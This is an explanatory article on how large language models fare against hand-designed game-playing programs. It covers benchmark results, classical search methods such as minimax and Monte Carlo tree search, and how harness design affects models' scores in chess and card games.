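# Large language models as players against hand-designed algorithms in competitive games

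## What is being compared, and why

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can play board and card games if someone describes the position in words and asks for a move. Researchers use such games to measure strategic reasoning, the ability to choose well when the result also depends on what opponents do. In many of these tests, the opponents are programs whose rules or search procedures people wrote by hand.

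*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) seated one language model at a four-player table with three hand-designed programs. The game, adapted from the German card game Kuhhandel, mixes auctions with bluffing: players bid for animal cards, make each other face-down money offers, and score only for complete sets of four. The programs follow simple, fixed rules and do not learn. One tracks every card it has seen and bids just above what it estimates a rival can afford. Another chases sets that are close to complete, and a third limits its spending each turn. Six models played 28 games each, and a model evenly matched with the programs would win about seven. Gemini 3 Flash won 19 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 14. The other four won between zero and four games each, and their average scores were below those of all three programs. The study used cheap models set to reason only briefly, so its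 results are weak evidence about the best models of the day.

### The two kinds of player

A *language-model player* is a large language model that reads the game state as text and names a move each turn. In Cattle Trade, the text lists the model's own money and animals, the other players' animals, recent events and the legal options, and the model replies with an action in a set format. Software called the harness writes this text, checks the reply and passes the move to the game. The model was not built for the game, although its training text may well have included the rules and, for chess, many recorded games.

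A *hand-designed algorithm* is a game-playing program whose rules or search procedure people wrote, rather than one that learned its policy through training. The simplest picks legal moves at random, and researchers use it as a minimum baseline. A *heuristic bot* picks moves by fixed rules or scores without searching ahead. The three Cattle Trade programs are heuristic bots, and some papers call such programs code agents. Search algorithms look ahead. Minimax assumes that each side will play its best reply, and works back from future positions to the present one. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations and runs more of them for the moves that look promising.

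The two kinds of player choose moves in very different ways. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, a Google DeepMind announcement, contrasts chess engines, which evaluate millions of positions per second, with language models, which use pattern recognition and a kind of intuition to narrow down the moves they consider. The difference in speed is beyond dispute, but the claim about intuition is less certain because it relies on the reasoning that models write out before they move, which may not match the process that produced the move.

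### Where "hand-designed" stops

Some programs only partly fit the definition of a hand-designed algorithm, and chess engines are the clearest example. A chess engine has a search, which generates lines of play, and an evaluation, which scores the positions at the end of them. For decades people wrote both. Stockfish, the strongest engine that runs on ordinary processors, added a neural network to its evaluation in 2020, and with version 16.1 its developers announced that they had removed the handcrafted evaluation completely. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, using scores from a network belonging to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Stockfish's search is still code that people wrote and tuned.

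In *BotzoneBench*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested language models against ladders of bots graded by strength. Where they could, they filled each rung with a mix of rule-based bots, search-based bots, and bots trained on examples or by trial and error. A model's place on such a ladder is a sound measure of how well it plays, but weaker evidence on whether explicit rules can beat a language model, because some of the opponents do not run on explicit rules.

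A system described as a language model can also contain part of a chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports on Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model with a board-reading network from the engine Leela Chess Zero inside it. Queen rates 2697 on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The engine network rates 2987 by itself. The language model rates 514 without the network, and its true strength could be lower, since it lost all 32 of its games in that condition. Anyone who reads that a language model plays grandmaster chess should check what other components the system includes.

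"Hand-designed" is best treated as a matter of degree. A random mover and the Cattle Trade programs are entirely hand-designed, current Stockfish is partly hand-designed, and a bot whose whole policy came from training is not hand-designed.

### Kinds of game

In a game of *perfect information*, such as chess, Reversi or tic-tac-toe, every player can see the whole position. In a game of *imperfect information*, something relevant is hidden, usually the opponents' cards. Game theorists call the set of situations that look the same to a player an information set, and its size indicates how much the player has to guess. In two-player Texas Hold'em poker, a player who has just picked up two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. Li and colleagues put the average information set in the official international form of mahjong at around 10⁴⁸ situations.

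Chance and hidden information are separate properties. Backgammon, for example, has dice but no hidden information. Still, the games in a test set tend to have both or neither. Of the eight games that Li and colleagues chose, the five board games have neither, and poker, mahjong and the Chinese card game Fight the Landlord have both.

The number of sides also matters. Two-player games are usually zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and minimax depends on this. That assumption no longer holds with three or more independent rivals. A player can suffer because one opponent carelessly sells another a card that the buyer needed, and second place may or may not have any value. Win rates also need a different baseline, since an average player wins half of its games at a table of two and a quarter at a table of four. In team games, players must also consider their partners.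 In Fight the Landlord, two peasants share a win against a single landlord, so passing to let a partner keep the lead can be the right move. In Werewolf, which Google's Game Arena platform added in February 2026, a team of villagers tries to find the werewolves among them, and the players do everything by talking.

### Why researchers use fixed opponents

A win rate against a fixed program will mean the same thing in two years, so future models can be placed on the same scale. Researchers call such an opponent an *anchor* when they know its strength. Language models can also be ranked by playing one another, but Li and colleagues object that such a ranking is only relative. It records who beat whom in a particular pool, and the pool changes every few months as companies release new models and withdraw old ones.

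A game-playing program is a fixed point of comparison only if its version and settings stay the same, along with the type of machine if its search is limited by time. Updates can make an engine noticeably stronger. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more, enough for an expected score of about 56% against Stockfish 18. A search program with a time limit also gets stronger on a faster computer.

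The other argument for using anchors is that the number of pairings grows more slowly as models are added. A round robin among *N* models needs *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairings, which grows with the square of *N*. Testing the same models against a fixed set of *K* anchors needs *N* × *K* pairings, which grows in proportion to *N*.

| Models | Pairings in a round robin | Pairings against six anchors |
|---|---|---|
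| 8 | 28 | 48 |
| 40 | 780 | 240 |
| One more, after 40 | 40 extra | 6 extra |

With only eight models, a round robin takes fewer games than playing every model against the anchor programs. Using anchors takes fewer games once there are more than about twice as many models as anchors, and the saving then grows quickly. Each game against a program also costs less because only one player is a language model. Unreliable model services are a further problem for round robins. When Li and colleagues ran a small Reversi tournament among models as a check, GPT-5.2 could not complete its schedule because the service was unstable. The ranking of the models that did finish agreed with their results against the bots, although with four games per pair this is only mild support.

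Google chose a round robin for Game Arena, which it introduced in August 2025 in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, and promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. At that rate, 40 models would need over 78,000 games. A round robin gets harder as the players improve, so they cannot outgrow it as they can a ladder of fixed programs. Li and colleagues, who used such a ladder, acknowledge that their chess bots are too far apart in strength to separate the models well, and that they found few strong public bots for Texas Hold'em. A fixed program also has fixed weaknesses, and a player that finds one can win repeatedly without being much good otherwise. Li and colleagues reduced that risk by putting several differently built bots on each rung where enough bots existed.

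Simple programs also have the advantage that people can read them. When a language model loses to a program that counts cards and bids accordingly, the source code contains everything that was needed to beat it, whereas a loss to another language model does not show what the winner did better.

### From Deep Blue to reasoning models

Programmers have written chess engines since the 1950s. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, using special hardware that examined about 200 million positions a second and an evaluation designed largely by hand. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and trained for nine hours by playing against itself. It then played 100 games from the normal starting position against Stockfish 8, which still had a handcrafted evaluation, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero still relied on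 a tree search written by people, which its learned network guided. Stockfish soon adopted neural networks as well, and by 2025 general language models were expected to lose to either program. Google's announcement of Game Arena stated that both "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

The first tests of general language models were far less demanding. Liga and Pasetto (2023), in *Testing spatial reasoning of Large Language Models*, planned to pit a number of models against minimax at tic-tac-toe, but had to exclude several, including LLaMA 2 and Falcon, that could not follow the instructions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 remained, and the best result they could achieve was a draw. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GameBench*, tested models on nine less familiar games, chosen because they could find no published strategy guides for them. Plain GPT-4 received a lower overall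 rating than a player that moved at random. Costarelli and colleagues attributed this mostly to one game in which GPT-4 lost every match, and thought their method of combining results across games had lowered its rating too much. When prompted to reason step by step before answering, GPT-4 rated above the random player but still well below a human.

The main change after that was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, and only reasoning models scored above 50%. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won every game. Models without such training lost most of their games by failing to return a valid action rather than by checkmate. A few months later, Li and colleagues tested five flagship models,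 including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and all five passed the test against a random mover in eight different games. Passing meant winning at least half of the decided games, and DeepSeek-3.2 only just managed it at poker, with eight wins and eight losses. Random movers have since become a check that a model can play at all, and the open question is how strong an opponent it can beat.

Any answer depends on when the models were tested. Most of the models in published matches are older or cheaper than the strongest ones of December 2026, partly because testing takes time and partly because it is expensive. In Cattle Trade, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the cheap models, wrote about 275,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers count and charge for text) in a single game. If an older model beat a given program, its successors probably can too, but a loss applies only to that model at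 that setting, and a newer model may already have beaten the same program.

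## How hand-designed algorithms choose a move

Every hand-designed player starts with a position and a list of legal moves. The simplest program picks a move at random, while the strongest ones play through thousands of possible continuations before choosing. Several of these methods are about as old as the general-purpose computer. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described a player that moves at random, a formula for scoring positions and a minimax search.

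### Random movers

A uniform random mover chooses each legal move with equal probability. In a chess position with 20 legal moves, it plays each one 5% of the time, whether the move wins the game or loses the queen. It needs no knowledge beyond the rules, so it works in any game. *Board Game Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) includes such a player in its software for testing language models.

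Shannon played a few games of chess against a random mover and generally checkmated it in four or five moves. In the game he printed, he brought out a bishop and then his queen, both aimed at a pawn next to the enemy king. The random player moved a bishop and a knight, and Shannon's queen took the pawn, giving checkmate. Shannon estimated the chance of random play beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, in a game at about 1 in 10⁷⁵.

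A player can still do worse than random by helping its opponent. Shannon's example is a player that advances the two pawns sheltering its own king, which allows mate on the second move. A score below a random mover's therefore suggests a systematic fault, such as a misread rule, rather than ignorance of strategy.

### Heuristic bots

A heuristic bot scores each legal action by a fixed rule and plays the one with the highest score. For *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote one such bot for each of ten strategy board games. Their bots follow the scores with 90% probability and otherwise pick at random from all legal actions, including the top-scoring one. With 20 legal actions, a bot therefore plays the top-scoring action 90.5% of the time.

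A program without a random element always makes the same move in the same position. Shannon pointed out that an opponent who beats such a program once can win every time by repeating the same moves. To prevent this, he proposed that the machine choose at random, but only among moves it rated nearly equal.

A heuristic bot is only as good as its rules, and it does not check what the opponent can do next. For example, a chess bot that scores each capture by the value of the captured piece will take a defended pawn with its queen and lose the queen on the next move. Simple bots can be respectable opponents in games where the opponent's replies matter less, or where the bot's rules already account for them, as the three Cattle Trade programs were.

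### Minimax

A program using minimax chooses a move by considering the opponent's replies. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so nine positions can arise. The program gives each position a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. Black will pick the reply that leads to the lowest number, so the value of each White move is the lowest of its three numbers. White plays the move with the highest value.

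| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +10 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +6 | −6 |

The values in the last column come from Shannon's own example, and the other six numbers are illustrative. White plays A even though B leads to the two best positions in the table, because White would reach them only if Black made a mistake. To look further ahead, the program repeats this procedure from the far end of the tree back to the present position, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is.

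A program can reach the same decision by scoring only six of the nine positions. Scoring all three replies to A shows that White can guarantee +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so Black can hold B to −7 or less. B is therefore worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply to C (+3) does not rule C out, but the second (−6) does, so the program skips the third. This method is called *alpha-beta pruning*, after the two values that the program updates as it searches, which are the best results each side can already guarantee.

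The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had started with B, gone on to C and finished with A, it would have scored all nine. Chess programs therefore try the moves that are likely to be good, such as captures, before the others. If there are 35 legal moves at every turn, a search of two moves by each side has about 1.5 million end positions, but with perfect ordering alpha-beta needs to score only about 2,450 of them. Good ordering lets a program search up to twice as deep with the same effort, and it still plays the move that full minimax would have chosen at that depth.

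Dice add another layer to the tree. At each roll, the program averages the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking a maximum or a minimum. Two dice can fall in 21 distinguishable ways, so each roll included in the search multiplies the number of positions by 21.

### Evaluation when the search must stop

In tic-tac-toe, a program can follow every line of play to the end of the game and score each position in the tree as a win, draw or loss. A program that does this never loses, so the language models that Liga and Pasetto tested against minimax could do no better than draw.

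Chess has too many lines of play for a machine to check them all. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves by White and Black, and about 10¹²⁰ lines of play in a game where each side makes 40 moves. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

The program has to stop early and estimate who stands better. The formula that makes the estimate is the *evaluation function*. Shannon offered one as an illustration, with these weights:

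| Feature | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

The program adds up White's points and subtracts Black's. Each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) lowers its owner's score by half a point. Suppose White has a rook where Black has only a bishop (+2), and White has one more isolated pawn (−0.5) and eight more legal moves (+0.8) than Black. The position scores +2.3, a little over two pawns in White's favour. The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else combined. Shannon called the weights for weak pawns (0.5) and legal moves (0.1) rough estimates, and thought programmers should settle such values by experiment.

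A formula like this gives badly wrong scores in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken Black's, the formula puts White nine points ahead, although Black is about to take back. Shannon's solution was to search at least two moves deep and then continue, up to about ten, until no piece was under immediate threat and no king was in check. Chess engines still do something similar. This helps with captures, but a program that searches six moves ahead cannot detect a slower attack that takes eight, unless its evaluation function includes the signs of one.

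Shannon also doubted the value of examining every move. Searching three moves deep for each side meant evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one position per microsecond. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked a chess master to think aloud, the master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon therefore proposed a second type of program that would follow checks, captures and threats at length and drop most other moves. Such a program can discard the strongest move, which sometimes looks bad at first, for example because it leaves a piece where the opponent can take it.

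Minimax works well when somebody knows how to score an unfinished position. Chess players had centuries of experience to draw on for this, but a new card game or a complicated board game may have no useful scoring formula.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does not use an evaluation function (*Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, 2023). It estimates the value of a move by playing the game to the end many times and counting the results. The method was developed in 2006 for Go, in which programs had been weak. According to the survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021), it raised Go programs from 14 kyu, the level of an average amateur, to 5 dan, an advanced level just short of professional play.

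The program builds a tree of positions in memory, which at the start contains only the present one. It then repeats four steps:

1. *Selection*: it moves down the tree from the present position, choosing a branch at each point by a fixed rule.
2. *Expansion*: when it comes to a position with an untried move, it plays the move and adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. *Simulation*: it plays on from there to the end of the game with random moves, a stage also known as a playout.
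4. *Backpropagation*: it adds the result to the records of every position that it passed through in the tree.

The selection rule has to divide the program's effort between moves that have done well and moves that it has hardly tried. The usual one is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). In *A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016), it has the following form. Once the program has tried every move at least once, it selects the one with the highest value of

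*w*/*n* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *w* is the number of wins after the move, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the position before the move, and *c* is a constant. The first part is the move's win rate so far. The second part is a bonus that is large for moves with few visits and shrinks as the visits accumulate.

Suppose a position has been visited 100 times and has two moves, and *c* is 1.4. Move A has won 36 of its 60 simulations, and move B has won 22 of its 40.

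| Move | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36/60 = 0.60 | 1.4 × √(4.605/60) ≈ 0.39 | ≈ 0.99 |
| B | 22/40 = 0.55 | 1.4 × √(4.605/40) ≈ 0.48 | ≈ 1.03 |

The program explores B next, although A has the better win rate. If the next two simulations of B are both losses, B's total falls just below A's and the program returns to A. If the first is a win, B's total stays above A's.

The result depends on *c*. If *c* is halved to 0.7, A scores about 0.794 and B about 0.788, so the program would keep exploring A. Świechowski and colleagues recommend trying √2, or about 1.41, first when results lie between 0 and 1, and add that the best value varies from game to game.

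When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average result or, in many versions, the one with the most visits. Both rules would choose A here. The bonus affects only what the program explores. MCTS suits games with a clock because it can stop after any number of simulations and still choose a move.

At the opponent's turns, the program must choose moves that are good for the opponent. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes the standard method of reversing the sign of the results at alternate levels of the tree. As simulations accumulate, most of the visits go to the opponent's best replies, and the average results approach the minimax values.

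The averages in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) may approach the minimax values slowly. In the minimax table, Black's three replies to move B average +4, while the replies to A average only +2. B is therefore the better move against random replies, and it scores higher in early simulations. Its average drops only after the program has tried the −7 reply often enough to concentrate on it. If the program runs out of simulations before then, it plays B and loses material. Świechowski and colleagues report that this makes games with many tactical traps, such as chess, particularly difficult for MCTS. They use the term "optimistic actions" for moves that look promising at first but have a simple refutation.

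Playouts often work better when the moves are somewhat sensible rather than purely random, and programmers can use a heuristic bot's scores to choose those moves. But this requires them to write game-specific rules again, and those rules can also be misleading. Świechowski and colleagues caution that most modifications of the basic method introduce a bias, which may help in one problem and hurt in another.

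The number of legal moves, or *branching factor*, is the other main difficulty. Świechowski and colleagues put it at about 35 for chess, roughly 180 for Go, and 10⁵⁰ or more for the real-time strategy game StarCraft. With 1,000 simulations, a program can try each move about 28 times in a typical chess position and five or six times in Go. In StarCraft, it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible actions, so designers have to narrow the choices beforehand, for example by letting the search choose among a few ready-made scripts for groups of units.

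### Hidden cards

Minimax and basic MCTS cannot start from a position that is partly hidden from the program. In card games, the program can get around this by guessing the unseen cards. It deals them at random in a way that fits what it knows, searches the resulting game as if all the cards were face up, repeats this for many deals, and plays the move that does best overall. Bridge programs have reached the level of human experts this way.

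The method has a flaw called *strategy fusion*. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) illustrates it with a small abstract game, restated here with cards. A player can take a small sure gain or guess which of two face-down cards is the ace, winning a point if right and losing one if wrong. The guess gains nothing on average, so the player should take the sure gain. But in each imagined deal the program knows where the ace is, so it always picks correctly. It therefore values the gamble at a full point and chooses it. Such a program also gives no value to playing a card to gain information or to keeping its own hand secret.

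Information set Monte Carlo tree search (ISMCTS), which Cowling and colleagues introduced, still deals the hidden cards at random, but it makes a new deal for every simulation and collects all the results in a single tree. Each point in the tree stands for an information set, not one exact deal. In the example with the ace, "pick the left card" therefore has a single record across all the deals. It wins in about half of them and loses in the other half, so its average is near zero, and the program takes the sure gain.

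The selection rule needs adjusting because an opponent can play a card only in the deals where they hold it. If that is one deal in a hundred, the card will have very few visits, and the ordinary formula will give it a huge bonus whenever it appears. Cowling and colleagues therefore replace *N*, the total number of visits, with the number of visits on which the move was available.

Some moves are partly hidden, such as a face-down money offer in Cattle Trade. Cowling and colleagues designed a version for these moves that keeps a separate tree for each player. An opponent's tree records only that somebody made an offer.

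ISMCTS was tested in three games, with 10,000 simulations per decision in the main comparison. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game with concealed pieces, it beat the deal-by-deal method clearly as the Dark side and by a smaller margin as the Light side. In Fight the Landlord, the two methods performed equally well. Strategy fusion does little harm in that game, and the shared tree has many more branches because it must include every play that any possible hand allows.

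ISMCTS is limited in games with bidding and bluffing because it treats every possible deal as equally likely, whatever the opponents have done. After a large raise in poker, it still samples weak hands as often as strong ones. Cowling and colleagues accepted this because they had found that even perfect knowledge of the opponents' habits helped only slightly in a simplified Fight the Landlord, but they acknowledged that poker is different. Strong poker play also requires a player to vary its actions in set proportions so that opponents cannot read them. ISMCTS varies its moves because its simulations are random, but it does not guarantee the right proportions.

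### Three or more players

With three or more independent players, the program needs one number for each player, rather than a single number, to describe a result. It also needs an assumption about what each player wants.

Suppose that player X is considering a move after which Y can end the game in either of two ways. The final scores for X, Y and Z would be 5, 4 and 1 in the first case, and 0, 3 and 7 in the second. If Y wants as many points as possible, Y chooses the first and X wins. A program that extends minimax by assuming that every opponent tries to minimize X's score predicts that Y will choose the second and X will come last. If only finishing places count, Y comes second either way and has no reason of its own to prefer one ending, although the choice decides whether X or Z wins.

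MCTS handles this more easily than minimax. Its backpropagation step records every player's result, and its selection rule uses the result of whoever is to move. This method relies on the assumption that all players pursue their own results, which the designer can define as points, places or outright wins. The assumption fails against a rival who bears a grudge or plays carelessly. Minimax can use the same scheme, but it then loses most of the benefit of alpha-beta pruning, because the argument for skipping moves depends on one side's gain being the other's loss.

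The search also becomes shallower with more players. If every player has ten legal moves, one round of turns can play out in 100 ways with two players and 10,000 with four, so a program with a fixed amount of computation cannot plan as many of its own turns ahead in the four-player game.

### Setting the strength

Researchers can make most of these programs stronger or weaker, which is a large part of their value as opponents. With minimax, they mainly adjust the search depth, and Shannon noted that a designer can also add or omit terms in the evaluation function. With programs that simulate games, they adjust the number of simulations or the time allowed per move. Some programs use both limits, such as the ISMCTS player of Zhang and colleagues, which stops at 1,024 simulations and aims to finish within 30 seconds.

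*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) measured the effect of such a control, at six settings, on 17 language models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The models played a two-player trading card game invented for the study. Their opponent runs a set number of random playouts for every legal move, without building a tree, and plays the move that won most often.

| Playouts per legal move | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
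|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate of the models | 35.8% | 24.3% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The models' average win rate fell by 25 percentage points when the algorithm went from one playout per move to ten, and by only about eight more when it went from ten to 1,000. These averages are not exactly comparable because some models played only at some of the settings, but individual models show the same decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash won 46.0% of its games against one playout per move, 36.6% against two, 17.2% against five and 15.0% against ten.

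More sophisticated search did not make a stronger opponent in this game. When Alrashed and colleagues replaced the plain playouts with MCTS on a budget of two to ten simulations, three Qwen3 models won between 56% and 73% of their games, far more than they had won against the plain playouts. They suggest that such a small budget gives MCTS far fewer completed games to learn from, and that the hidden cards and late payoffs add to the problem. The budgets also seem to be counted differently. Ten playouts for every legal move come to about 35 in an average position of this game, whereas ten MCTS simulations appear to be ten in all, so a budget of two would be too small for MCTS to try each move once.

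Extra simulations help at larger budgets. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, Cowling and colleagues matched two copies of the deal-by-deal program, giving one 40 times as many simulations. That copy won 73.2% of its games as Light and 83.0% as Dark. An algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to its strength unless its simulation budget is also given.

Chess engines usually also offer a numbered skill level. Stockfish does, as does Komodo Dragon, which researchers have used against language models. At its lower levels, Stockfish considers several candidate moves and sometimes deliberately plays one that is not the best. This weakens an engine differently from a depth limit. An engine with a shallow search makes few errors within the few moves it searches but cannot account for anything beyond them; Shannon predicted that such a machine would play "brilliantly" up to its limits.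 An engine with a low skill level may find a long combination and then give a piece away. Two engines with the same rating can therefore test different abilities. A player needs a long-term plan to beat the shallow engine, but may beat the low-skill one just by waiting for a blunder and noticing it.

### Built-in advantages

All of these programs, including the random mover, receive the exact state of the game as data. Shannon represented a chess position as 64 numbers between −6 and +6, one for each square, and the program computed the legal moves from them. A program like this always has an exact record of where each piece stands, and if its code is correct, it never attempts an illegal move. Its arithmetic is also exact, so a heuristic bot that counts the cards played will still have the right count on the last turn of a long game.

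The search programs also have a simulator, a working copy of the game in which they can try a move, check the result and undo it. Minimax and MCTS both depend on it. A language model normally receives a description of the current position and has to work out the consequences of a move in its own text, and it can make a mistake at any step. When a search program beats a language model, some of the margin may come from the simulator rather than from better evaluation of positions.

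In games with hidden information, a program that copies the real game for its simulations also copies the opponents' cards. Cowling and colleagues built such a "cheating" player as a benchmark, and in *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation* it beat every version that could not see the hidden information by a large margin. To play fairly, a search program has to deal the unseen cards again before each simulation, as ISMCTS does.

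Shannon thought his machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes, and the only way to improve its play was to improve the program. The same is true of the fixed opponents in these tests.

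## How a language model is made to play

A language model plays through a harness, the software that describes each position to the model and passes its reply to the game. Whoever builds the harness decides what the model can see, how long it can reason and what happens after an illegal move. These choices can change a model's score by 20 points or more.

### One turn, step by step

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, the technical report on Google's platform, print the prompt for a chess move near the end of a game. It has five parts:

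| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Position | 8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54 |
| History | Every move so far, from 1. e4 c5 to 54. Kh3 |
| Side | Black |
| Task | Play the strongest legal move, after reasoning step by step |
| Answer format | "Final Answer: X", where X is the move in standard notation |

The position is in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board row by row from the top. Lower-case letters are Black's pieces, capitals are White's, and digits count empty squares. The row "1p3r2" therefore has one empty square, a black pawn, three empty squares, a black rook and two more empty squares. The "b" after the board means it is Black's turn. Black has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5, and White has only a king on h3.

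The model writes out its reasoning and finishes with a move. Black can give checkmate here by moving the rook to h5, so the ideal reply ends with "Final Answer: Rh5#". The harness extracts the move from that line and checks it against the rules. It accepts small notation errors, such as a missing checkmate sign. If the move is legal, the harness updates the board and the other player's turn begins.

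Suppose the model answers "Kg3" instead, which would illegally put Black's king next to White's. The harness replies in one line that the move was not legal and that the model should try again. It gives no reason and lists no alternatives. The model gets three retries and loses the game if they all fail.

Kolasani and colleagues spread a turn over several exchanges. The opening prompt in LLM Chess tells the model that it is a professional chess player with the black pieces, but does not include the position. It offers three actions: "get_current_board", "get_legal_moves", and "make_move" followed by a move. In the printed sample turn, the model first requests the board and receives a diagram made of chess symbols. It then requests the legal moves and receives a list of moves, each written as a starting square and a destination. Its third reply is "make_move e7e5", which advances the king's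 pawn two squares and ends the turn. The model has up to ten exchanges per turn and three attempts at each exchange, and it loses the game if it uses up either allowance. This design tests simple tool use in addition to chess ability.

### What the model can see

The chess prompts in three of the main benchmarks give the model different information:

| | LLM Chess | Game Arena | BotzoneBench |
|---|---|---|---|
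| Position | Diagram, on request | FEN | Grid of piece codes |
| Earlier moves | No | Yes | No |
| Legal moves | On request | No | Always listed |

Kolasani and colleagues left out the earlier moves because a chess engine can choose its move from the position alone. In early trials, the longer prompt with those moves also made some models worse at following instructions. Kolasani and colleagues made the legal moves available because many models could not play consistently without them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wanted models to work out which moves were legal. They included the history as well as the FEN because some early models had trouble reading FEN but handled a list of moves well.

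Li and colleagues listed the legal moves in BotzoneBench so that the results would depend on strategy rather than on knowledge of the rules. But the list also spares the model some analysis. In chess, a model whose king is in check can find every move that gets it out of check in the list. In Fight the Landlord, the prompt also includes a count of the unseen cards of each rank, so the model, unlike a human player, does not have to keep track of them.

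Prompts can also contain advice. Li and colleagues' prompt for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, recommends looking for rows of four and for threes with open ends, although they describe their prompts as free of strategy hints. The Gomoku prompt lists the occupied squares instead of the legal moves. For poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wrote the instructions with help from professional players. Under these instructions, the model should maximize its expected winnings, start from game-theoretically optimal play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. The researchers argue that without a stated goal, a model might reasonably play to protect its chips or to entertain. The model also sees all the earlier hands in a block of 100, including the opponent's cards, so it can look for habits to exploit.

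### When the reply is not a legal move

The penalty for an illegal reply is much harsher in some games than in others. In Game Arena's chess games, a model that runs out of retries loses the whole game. In its poker games, a second illegal action in a row is treated as a check, or as a fold if there is a bet to call, so the model loses at most what it has put into that hand. In Werewolf, a model that keeps sending unreadable replies loses only its turn.

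The number of retries allowed after an illegal move also matters. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview needed fewer than 0.2 retries per chess game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five, and often more than ten. If the first illegal move lost the game, those last two models would hardly ever finish a game.

Many failures come from the format of the reply rather than the chess. In LLM Chess, 62% of the faults were replies in which the harness could not find an action, and the other 38% were illegal moves. Kolasani and colleagues tried to fix this for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that often broke the format. They had another model, without special reasoning training, write the final reply after seeing DeepSeek-R1's suggestions and two from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Against an opponent that moved at random, DeepSeek-R1 alone had scored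 32.3%, counting draws as half, and only 62.4% of its games had run to a natural end. With the extra models, every game did, and the score rose to 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1 mini never beat the random opponent when it filled all the roles itself, so most of the improvement probably came from readable replies rather than better chess.

### How much the format changes the score

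Kolasani and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to measure its effect. Two reasoning models at their low setting, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, each played 30 games in every version of the harness against an opponent that chose its moves at random.

| Version of the harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: diagram and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
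| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board as plain letters and dots | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board as FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board as FEN, no legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Earlier moves added, both always in the prompt | 66.7% | 95.0% |

With 30 games per version, differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the largest ones are less likely to be. Putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt, leaving the model only one action to take, raised o4-mini's score by 23 points. FEN raised it by almost as much, although Grok 3 Mini scored about the same with every board format. FEN may have helped because it records castling rights and the diagram does not, but that would not explain why plain letters and dots also helped o4-mini.

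When both versions use FEN, o4-mini lost about eight points without the legal moves and Grok 3 Mini lost 27. The paper makes this comparison in an appendix. Its main text instead compares the version without legal moves to the standard version, and treats o4-mini's rise from 73.3% to 86.7% as a gain. That comparison is unfair because the version without legal moves also switched to FEN, which gives the castling rights a model needs to work out what is legal.

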